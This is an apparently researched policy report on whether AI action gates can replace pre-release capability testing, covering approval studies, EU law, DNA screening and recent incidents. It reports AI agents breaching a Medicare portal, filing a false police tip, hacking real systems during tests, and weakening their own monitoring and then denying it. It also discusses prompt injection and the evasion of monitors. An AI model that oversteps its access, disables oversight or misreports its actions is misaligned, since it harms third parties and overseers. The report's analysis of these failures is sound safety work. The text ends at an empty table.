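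In model review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter. The reduction was small and the session was short, but the result weakens the hope that people will review much better if a classifier shows them only the doubtful cases.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the rules group, all 31 participants who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many real users would welcome that call. Reading private messages is harder to defend, but 17 of 23 approved it. The study was a simulation with no real money or data at risk, and its four categories were broad. Narrower rules, such as one allowing emails only to current applicants, might lead more people to choose "allow" or "never".

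Participants felt equally in control under all three designs. An employer therefore cannot rely on satisfied users as evidence that a gate works.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even an attentive reviewer can approve every step and still let harm through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary, so there is no apparent reason to block the request without knowing where the file's contents came from.

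The same problem can arise without an attacker. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe four ways it can happen:

- **A total exceeds a limit.** An agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is below the limit of $100 per purchase, but together they break a daily limit of $250.
- **A figure changes after the check.** An insurance agent finds past losses of $210,000, below the $250,000 at which a manager must review the case. A later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again.
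- **Small judgements remove the reason for a review.** A file has four irregularities, and three or more require a manager's attention. Several steps each resolve one, until the manager never sees the file.
- **Summaries lose important facts.** Each summary is accurate but leaves something out, so the final reviewer approves a file that no longer mentions a pending lawsuit.

To fix the first problem, the gate must keep a running total. To fix the second, it must repeat the check on the final figure. For the other two, it must go back to the original evidence, which is impossible if an earlier step has discarded it. Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work for a vendor, propose software that would do all this but report no test of it.

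Some experimental evidence suggests that a gate works better when it takes an agent's earlier actions into account. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Qwen3-30B on a calendar task with a limit on the total information it could share. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent exceeded the limit through steps that were each permitted. A gate that compared every action with the agent's purpose only reduced the failures to 20. A gate that tracked the total information shared prevented all the failures and blocked no harmless runs. An agent running on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a gate, so how often this happens depends on the model.

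### Showing the reviewer the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tried to solve the invoice problem by changing what the reviewer sees. Their "Cumulative Consent Ledger" tracks where each file came from. Before an action runs, it shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect. In the invoice case, the reviewer would read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.

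Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests in a test of four kinds of approval prompt. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0 per cent of the harmful requests. This fell to 43.3 per cent when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it also included the user's instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth prompt, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence, and they approved 24.2 per cent of the harmful requests.

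Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the relevant facts. Whether the ledger adds anything over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a range that includes zero. People also took a median of 33 seconds with the ledger, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and they approved legitimate requests somewhat less often. The ledger did no better than the log for harm that depended on several linked steps.

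The system behind the ledger can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models, it cut the number of malicious runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When part of the record was missing, the system detected fewer violations. It also blocked much more legitimate work, because it treated gaps as a reason to stop.

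For the recruitment agent, this suggests having software track where applicants' data goes and block clear violations. The manager can then spend half a minute on each of a few serious decisions, with the relevant history on the same screen.

### Harm that appears only when someone compares cases

Unequal treatment of applicants is even harder to detect, because even the complete record of one case may not show it. Suppose an agent invites a younger applicant to an interview and rejects an equally qualified older one. The agent is allowed to send both emails, and either decision could be reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two.

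Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of this point for information that an agent discloses. Their example is an assistant that may share when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for the user's appointments affect what it offers. They state the rule for any two runs of the agent, *t* and *t′*:

If low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

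Here "low" is the declared task and other ordinary inputs, and "hi" is the sensitive information the agent can read. D selects the part of that information the task allows the agent to use. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the aspects of it that matter to the policy. If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted information, the agent's disclosures must also match in those aspects.

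A single run cannot break this rule, because it always matches itself. A gate that checks one run at a time must therefore either miss every violation or sometimes block an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a better classifier would not change this.

An experiment with nine AI models showed the same pattern. When the models judged the assistant's actions one by one, eight never blocked the violation, and the ninth did so in 3 of 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight caught it every time and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials.

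For the recruitment agent, the comparison is the paired-CV test that an evaluator would run. The employer can also remove information the agent should not use, such as applicants' ages, before it ranks anyone. The agent then cannot use that information directly, though a graduation date may still reveal roughly how old someone is.

### Whether the law requires a gate

The EU's AI Act does not generally require a check on each action an agent takes. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents fall under the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models because they are not a separate legal category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

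The most relevant rule is Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, which will apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, override or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

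Only one paragraph requires approval before action. It applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and does not cover hiring. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The software firm might therefore comply without requiring approval for every step. A manager who reviews the agent's rankings before anyone uses them can still reverse a mistake. But nobody can take back a rejection email once the applicant has read it, so for actions like this, approval in advance is probably the most convincing way to show effective oversight. However, a manager who approves nearly everything would formally satisfy Article 14 without providing much protection, and the article sets no minimum rate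 at which reviewers must catch mistakes.

"Article 14 at runtime" goes further and argues that oversight of agents is effective only if there is evidence for each action. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action is ordinary, but together they resemble theft. A critic replied on the forum that the first thing to ask is why the agent had all three permissions. Both points are useful, since an agent with fewer permissions can take fewer actions that need blocking. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise treats a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems as the provider's basic compliance task.

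A company also cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier by adding an approval button. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, and complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole.

The World Economic Forum offers a voluntary template, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A company uses it to list which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited for one agent in one workflow. Every action with serious consequences gets a checkpoint and a named approver, and every limit on the agent's authority needs to be enforced by technical means. Under the profile, no critical limit should depend solely on oversight by AI. A company that relied only on a classifier to protect its personnel records would not meet that condition.

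### Who checks that the gate works

Companies usually check their own gates, and even the World Economic Forum's profile relies on internal approval by the person responsible for the agent and the person who accepts the risk. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack auto mode, but the results cannot show whether a particular customer has configured it properly or switched it off. The quarterly testing that the AIUC-1 standard requires is the closest thing to regular outside verification.

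An outside verifier could check the recruitment agent's gate fairly easily by reading the rules, trying several forbidden actions on a copy of the system, and confirming that the gate blocks them. The verifier should also compare the gate's log with the records of the email server and the personnel database. Any email or deletion that appears in those records but not in the log bypassed the gate.

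## Whether action gates can replace testing before release

An employer can gate everything its recruitment agent does without knowing whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. If gates are enough for that agent, a lawmaker might ask whether they could replace slow, unreliable capability tests for every AI system.

### The case for relying on gates

The argument for replacing pre-release tests with action gates starts from the weakness of the tests. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and wrote counter-cases against its most important steps. In one, included in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they argue that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the safety claim was that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Such tests,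 they argue, cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes release. The reviewers wrote this as a deliberate challenge, not a balanced verdict, but weak elicitation and sandbagging are further reasons to doubt that the tests are enough.

Harm also depends on context, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email can look like any urgent request from a colleague. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model is never shown, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model.

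An action gate checks the proposed action itself. If the recruitment agent proposes to delete a personnel record, the gate can block the deletion however capable the model is, and even if the model is hiding its abilities. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on the software engineer Jeffrey Snover's blog, makes the purest version of this argument. It says that if a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", the intelligence of the model inside makes no difference to the system's safety.

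*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes controls on what an agent may do and leaves the model's behaviour out of scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that software outside the model make the final decision on each action. Safety training makes a model less likely to propose unauthorised actions but cannot rule them out.

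Few of these proponents would scrap capability tests, though a reader could conclude from their arguments that action gates can fully replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to continue as an early warning of what attackers can do with the latest models. Henri Sirkkavaara, the developer behind *Article 14 at runtime*, calls design decisions and runtime evidence complements. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 workshop whose participants left open whether security in one layer of an agent can make up for weakness in another.

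METR, which tests frontier models, argues against replacing testing before release, which it regards as probably necessary but not sufficient. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering focuses on the system and its setting. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas frontier models are usually tested for dangers that don't depend on any one application.

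### What would have to be true

Gates could replace capability tests only if four conditions held:

- Every route to serious harm passes through an action that a gate checks.
- Nobody who wants to cause harm can remove or bypass the gate.
- The gate can recognise harmful work by a model of that ability.
- The gate's errors are rare enough, or the damage reversible enough, to tolerate.

Security engineers call a check that covers every action "complete mediation". According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, complete mediation is harder to achieve with AI agents than with ordinary software, because a model chooses the next action instead of following a fixed route.

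There must also be evidence that the gate works. If a gate has never been seen to let a harmful action through, or a model has failed every hacking test, the reason may be that nobody has yet tried hard enough. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that software monitoring a system's safety conditions distinguish between "established", "violated" and "unknown", and count missing or outdated evidence as unknown. Anyone who rejects capability tests because failing to find something proves little has to apply the same standard to gates.

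### Advice that a person carries out

A gate on a chatbot's tools can block actions the chatbot proposes, but it cannot block an explanation of how to make a weapon or the harmful steps a user takes after reading it.

The developer could instead filter the chatbot's answers, treating each one as an action. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology. A filter strict enough to stop all useful help would also block students and vaccine researchers. How much of this blocking is acceptable depends on how much the model would help an attacker, which an uplift trial is meant to measure.

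In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to such worries that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials and doing the laboratory work. Their argument depends on what models add, so it can go out of date. A year later, people in Anthropic's uplift trial wrote better plans with Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone. The trial does not refute the argument, because a better plan is still far from a weapon, but somebody has to keep testing new models to know whether the argument still holds.

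### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers and decide whether to install a gate, and someone planning an attack will not install one.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is in use and found that commercial technology already supported fifteen of them. This is encouraging for companies that want to control their own systems, but the ratings are based on commercial services and hold only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the model itself. Further training can also remove controls built into the model, though controls on an outside platform can survive.

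For an open-weight model, publication is therefore the developer's last chance to act on a bad test result. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting releases gains little time and would require increasingly intrusive controls. They would rather governments invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power grids use AI to find their own security flaws.

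Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that restrictions alone would not last. But a hospital with a few months to prepare needs to know what it is preparing for, and capability tests are one of the few ways to find out. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that voluntary evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders more time.

Their own earlier judgement shows why testing has to continue. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Scaling Intelligence*. If open-weight models are only months behind, nobody can rely on the 2024 judgement today.

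### Models at work inside the developer

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes risks that arise before a model reaches any customer. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of this. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported on 30 September that thousands of Google employees were already using the model, while outside the company only vetted cyber defenders had access.

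One advantage of action gates is that a company can switch them on from the first day of internal use. METR recommends better internal monitoring for this reason. But it also recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and that they avoid developing models their safeguards cannot handle. To follow the last recommendation, a company needs some estimate of what its next model will be able to do.

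Internal gates also have weaknesses. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the gate. An agent that edits the company's code may be able to access the software meant to restrict it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the campaign group Secure AI Now, reports that METR later assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that relatively simple techniques could defeat the monitoring. The newsletter has a political aim, but its account gives companies another reason to test models earlier as well as gate them.

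### Work that the reviewer cannot follow

Google's teams are using Argon's agents to translate older code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. According to Riley, one of the projects is the core of an operating system, with more than 800,000 lines. A gate could easily stop an agent from deleting the project, but it is much harder to detect one subtly weakened security check among thousands of ordinary edits. No person could check the edits line by line as fast as the agents make them. Tabassi and colleagues warn that people risk losing meaningful control when agents act faster than anyone can review.

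A company can run automatic tests on the code or have a second model review it, but the second model has to be good enough to find what the first could hide. A company that doesn't know how capable its agent is cannot tell whether the reviewer is good enough, and a reviewer chosen for last year's agent may miss what this year's agent can hide.

Even a reviewer who understands the work may act too late. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* points out that periodic monitoring cannot protect against a failure that can happen arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. The check has to come before the action, or the system needs a guaranteed delay in which someone can intervene. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If a gate halts an agent halfway through moving a payroll database, the company may be unable to pay anyone until it repairs the damage.

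### Ten attempts at an 11 per cent miss rate

Even a gate that covers the right actions and understands them will make mistakes. Assume that a gate misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's automated review did in its coding study, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks all of ten dangerous attempts is 0.89^10, or about 31 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is:

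1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69, or 69 per cent.

Some harms need several dangerous steps. If an attack needs three, and the agent gets one try at each, the chance that all three pass is:

0.11^3 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that one block ends the attack. If the agent can try each step ten times, the chance of completing all three is 0.69^3, or about 33 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on what happens after a block. If all the dangerous attempts came one after another and the user stepped in after three blocks in a row, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the chance of an attempt passing before then would be about 30 per cent.

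Errors are also seldom independent. A classifier that mistakes a vague instruction for permission will probably do so again at the next step, and an attacker who can disguise one file can disguise others in the same way. In the extreme case, either all the dangerous actions in an attack fall into one blind spot or none do. The table compares this extreme case with independent errors, assuming an 11 per cent chance that the attack falls into the blind spot.

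| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten attempts passes | 69 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Three necessary steps all pass, with one try at each | 0.13 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Three necessary steps all pass, with ten tries at each | 33 per cent | 11 per cent |

A shared blind spot makes repetition less useful to an attacker, but it makes the three-step attack more than 80 times as likely to succeed when the attacker gets one try at each step. Real gates fall somewhere between independent misses and a fully shared blind spot. A skilled attacker can exploit both patterns by trying different disguises at the first step until one passes, then reusing it. If ten disguises have independent chances of working, and one that works once keeps working, the three-step attack succeeds about 69 per cent of the time.

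Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how bad a missed action would be, which none of these percentages measures. Ten attempts to issue a wrong $100 refund would cost a shop $110 on average and $1,000 at most. If each attempt were an attack on a hospital's network, even 0.13 per cent might be too high. To keep the chance that any of ten attempts passes to 1 per cent, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate.

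The shop knows the worst case because it set the refund limit. For a general agent, or a chatbot whose user carries out the actions, the worst case depends on what the model can do, so someone has to estimate that first. Tight permissions reduce this dependence but do not remove it, because they limit the damage only if the model cannot get around them, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces them. Checking whether it can do that requires a hacking test.

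### Screening DNA orders

Some gates are much further from the model, at the point where a person turns advice into something physical. For example, many laboratories buy synthetic DNA made to order. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is.

Screening of nucleic acid orders is an action gate that predates today's capability tests. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening practice to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Private groups were developing screening software by the mid-2000s. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a chatbot, a textbook or nobody, which makes it a good test of Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for defences outside the model.

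*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), makes the strongest case for action gates. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other points of intervention and found none as promising as securing the DNA supply. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 suppliers worldwide sell gene-length DNA. For this one kind of harm, nearly every route includes an action that a gate could check.

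A gate is easier to bypass if only some suppliers have one. IFP modelled an attacker who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen and may try again after a refusal. Patchy screening made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers screened. IFP recommends a target of at least 80 per cent. Part of the benefit is deterrence, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. These figures depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, and they can't be checked against real cases because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

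The United States adopted a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that a government standards agency has checked. The agency will also try to defeat the screening rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must block any job that the software has not authorised, except for limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

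It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it may not achieve the coverage that IFP considers necessary. It is also hard to reconcile with IFP's argument about deterrence, because researchers have to be able to identify certified suppliers, and that could help an attacker work out which ones to avoid. A law covering every supplier would solve both problems. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise the letter.

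Even full screening coverage would not make capability tests unnecessary, because AI can change what the screening has to recognise. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* examined four screening programs that their developers had recently patched to handle AI-redesigned proteins. Two were already robust, and the other two improved after further upgrades. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research programme, calls for screening to advance along with AI's abilities in biology. Somebody has to measure those abilities to know when screening needs another upgrade.

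Model developers can also help by watermarking the designs their tools produce. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins. A supplier could use a watermark to identify where a design came from, but only if the developer of the design tool had added one.

Screening also leaves other routes open. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, cites biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

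### Payment checks

Sirkkavaara compares action gates to the way retail banks give every transaction a risk score and refer a small fraction to a person. Payments are probably the case where gates could best replace testing before release. The bank knows the amount before the money leaves, and a daily limit holds however clever the customer's AI agent is. Fraud is also common and is usually discovered, so a bank can measure its miss rate and adjust its threshold. A laboratory or DNA supplier has no comparable record of attempted biological attacks.

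A bank checks the payment but may know nothing of the conversation that led to it. If a chatbot persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings, the payment still comes from her, on her usual device. A model much better at manipulation could make past fraud patterns a poor guide, so the bank would benefit from knowing what developers' manipulation tests had found. It could then lower the limit for first payments to new recipients, or add a delay, before the losses appeared in its own data.

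### Release to vetted users

A developer can also restrict who can use a model instead of gating its actions. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Google with Argon through its Fairwind Program. Google opened Fairwind on 3 September 2026 with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. By the end of the month, more than 650 organisations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

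In both cases, the developer based the restriction on what it had learned about the model's abilities. CFR reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the flaws it had found. Google said that releasing capabilities at Argon's level "requires a phased approach". Without some assessment of hacking ability, neither company would have known that it needed a gate or that security teams should get access first. Vetted release therefore depends on capability evaluation and cannot replace it.

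Vetting can, however, replace some of the checks on what users do. Members of Fairwind get Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, because defenders looking for flaws need answers that Google would refuse to give a stranger. Google then depends on each member to control its own staff and protect its logins. A larger programme gets more software repaired but creates more places from which access could leak.

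The benefit is also temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls Project Glasswing "important but insufficient", because open-weight models will soon have similar abilities and many hospitals and small public agencies cannot defend themselves. Developers could use the head start better by choosing members that repair widely used software or protect organisations without their own security teams.

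### Where gates are enough

Whether action gates can replace testing before release depends on the system and on who is asking. A company that deploys a narrow agent can often rely on gates without running its own capability tests, but the laboratory that built the underlying model must still run them. The table applies the four conditions to seven kinds of system.

| System | Worst plausible result of a miss | Can gates replace capability tests? |
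|---|---|---|
| An image sorter with two possible outputs | A wrong label | Yes, if a wrong label can do little damage |
| A refund agent with a daily limit | The full limit, lost each day until someone notices | Yes, if software outside the model enforces the limit |
| A recruitment agent that can email applicants and edit one database | Leaked files, lost records, unfair rejections | Mostly, for the employer, which still needs bias tests and backups |
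| An office agent that can run any command | Damage across the company's network | No, because the damage depends on the model's hacking ability |
| A public chatbot that answers biology questions | Serious help with a weapon | No, because a person carries out the harmful steps |
| An open-weight model | Any harm the model can help cause | No, because users can remove the gate |
| A research agent inside an AI laboratory | Sabotage or theft of a powerful model | No, because the laboratory must know how strong its gates have to be |

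Lawmakers could use this difference to avoid duplicate testing. An employer that installs a recruitment agent would gain little from running its own biological weapons test, and few employers could run one properly. The laboratory can test the model once, before its own staff use it widely, and give the results to every company that builds on it.

The employer mainly needs to know whether the model can break through the kind of restrictions its gate relies on. If the laboratory later supplies a model that is much better at hacking, the gate may no longer be enough, even though its rules are the same.

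## What each instrument would have caught in recent incidents

In June 2026, an AI agent got past restrictions that protected an Australian government website and had nothing to do with the agent's operator. That breach and four other cases allow a rough comparison of the instruments. An instrument can prevent a harm, limit its size or duration, or only record it for someone to find later.

### The Medicare portal

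According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task when it broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

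A risk tier would probably have made no difference, even if Australia had copied the EU's AI Act. Health research is not a listed use in the Act's Annex III, and nobody intended the agent to break into anything, so the high-risk duties would probably not have applied to it.

A capability evaluation would have tested whether the model could break into a website. The answer would have been useful to OpenAI, but only a behaviour test with realistic tasks could have shown whether the agent would break in when an ordinary research task became difficult.

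An action gate would have checked each request before it reached the portal. It could have confined the agent to approved sites or blocked attempts to get around an access control, and would probably have prevented the breach. Screening is harder when one site holds both public and non-public files, because requests for the two can look alike. Even if the gate had missed the breach, someone who regularly reviewed its log might have found it within days.

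A certifier would have looked at how OpenAI detects and reports incidents. This would not have kept the agent out, but it might have shortened the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

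In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying that it might have seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

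Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had not foreseen this case, and unforeseen cases are the usual weakness of fixed rules. A gate that blocked every form would have stopped the tip, but also many of the harmless tasks the exercise was for. Running the exercise on copies of webpages would have kept the tip from reaching the police without blocking those tasks.

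Practice copies of websites are risky if the agent can still reach the real ones. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents submitted about 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. A rule limiting the agents to the practice sites would have correctly left them with nothing to do.

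No capability threshold would have caught the police tip, because filling in a form takes no dangerous ability. Certification did not prevent it either. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate 18 months earlier, so it was probably still valid. This is a rare incident in which one of the instruments was apparently in place, although the certificate may not have covered internal exercises.

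### Hacking tests that reached real companies

Capability evaluations have caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

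A fifth incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports a similar failure in which one of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

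The misleading instructions explain only part of Claude's behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Someone could have prevented the four incidents in the outside partner's tests by trying, before each run, to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. An auditor could have insisted on this check, but only if the audit covered the partner as well as Anthropic. AISI would have learned nothing new from the same check, since it knew that the internet was on. AISI needed a gate that limited the model to the simulated network.

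Anthropic has since added a classifier to its own tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task so the agent can't try again, and alerts a person.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to Méndez's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026). Both agents were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that one agent had misread an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. One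 of the two agents later denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

No automatic check stopped either agent. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has since revised a review check. A cybersecurity researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. An action gate requiring a named person to approve any change to the monitoring would probably have prevented both incidents, provided the agents could not change the gate too.

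An evaluation for loss of control might have shown OpenAI that its models could interfere with monitoring, but it would have been less likely to reveal that an everyday instruction could trigger this interference. An auditor working at AI Assurance Level 2, with access to internal systems and staff, might have asked who could change the monitor's settings and found that the agents could. At Level 1, the auditor would mainly have tested the model and probably never seen the monitor.

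### Applicants rejected by hiring software

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and employers rejected him every time, once less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal court in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. Workday denies the allegations, and the court's decision did not settle whether the software discriminates.

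The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found this out when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants.

From December 2027, the EU's high-risk duties will require the provider of similar software to examine its data for bias, which could well expose a fixed age limit. A subtler bias would be easier to miss, because the provider checks its own compliance.

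An outside auditor might have done better, but only by comparing results across age groups. New York City's bias audits do not have to cover age, so an audit could miss that a tool rejected older people.

The usual capability evaluations would have found nothing. An action gate would probably also have let the rejections through, because each looks like an ordinary decision. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered the problem only by comparing two applications.

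### The incidents compared

In the table, F marks a fact (a reported event or the content of a published rule or test), and J marks a judgement about what an instrument would have done.

| Incident | Risk tier | Third-party certification or audit | Capability evaluation | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
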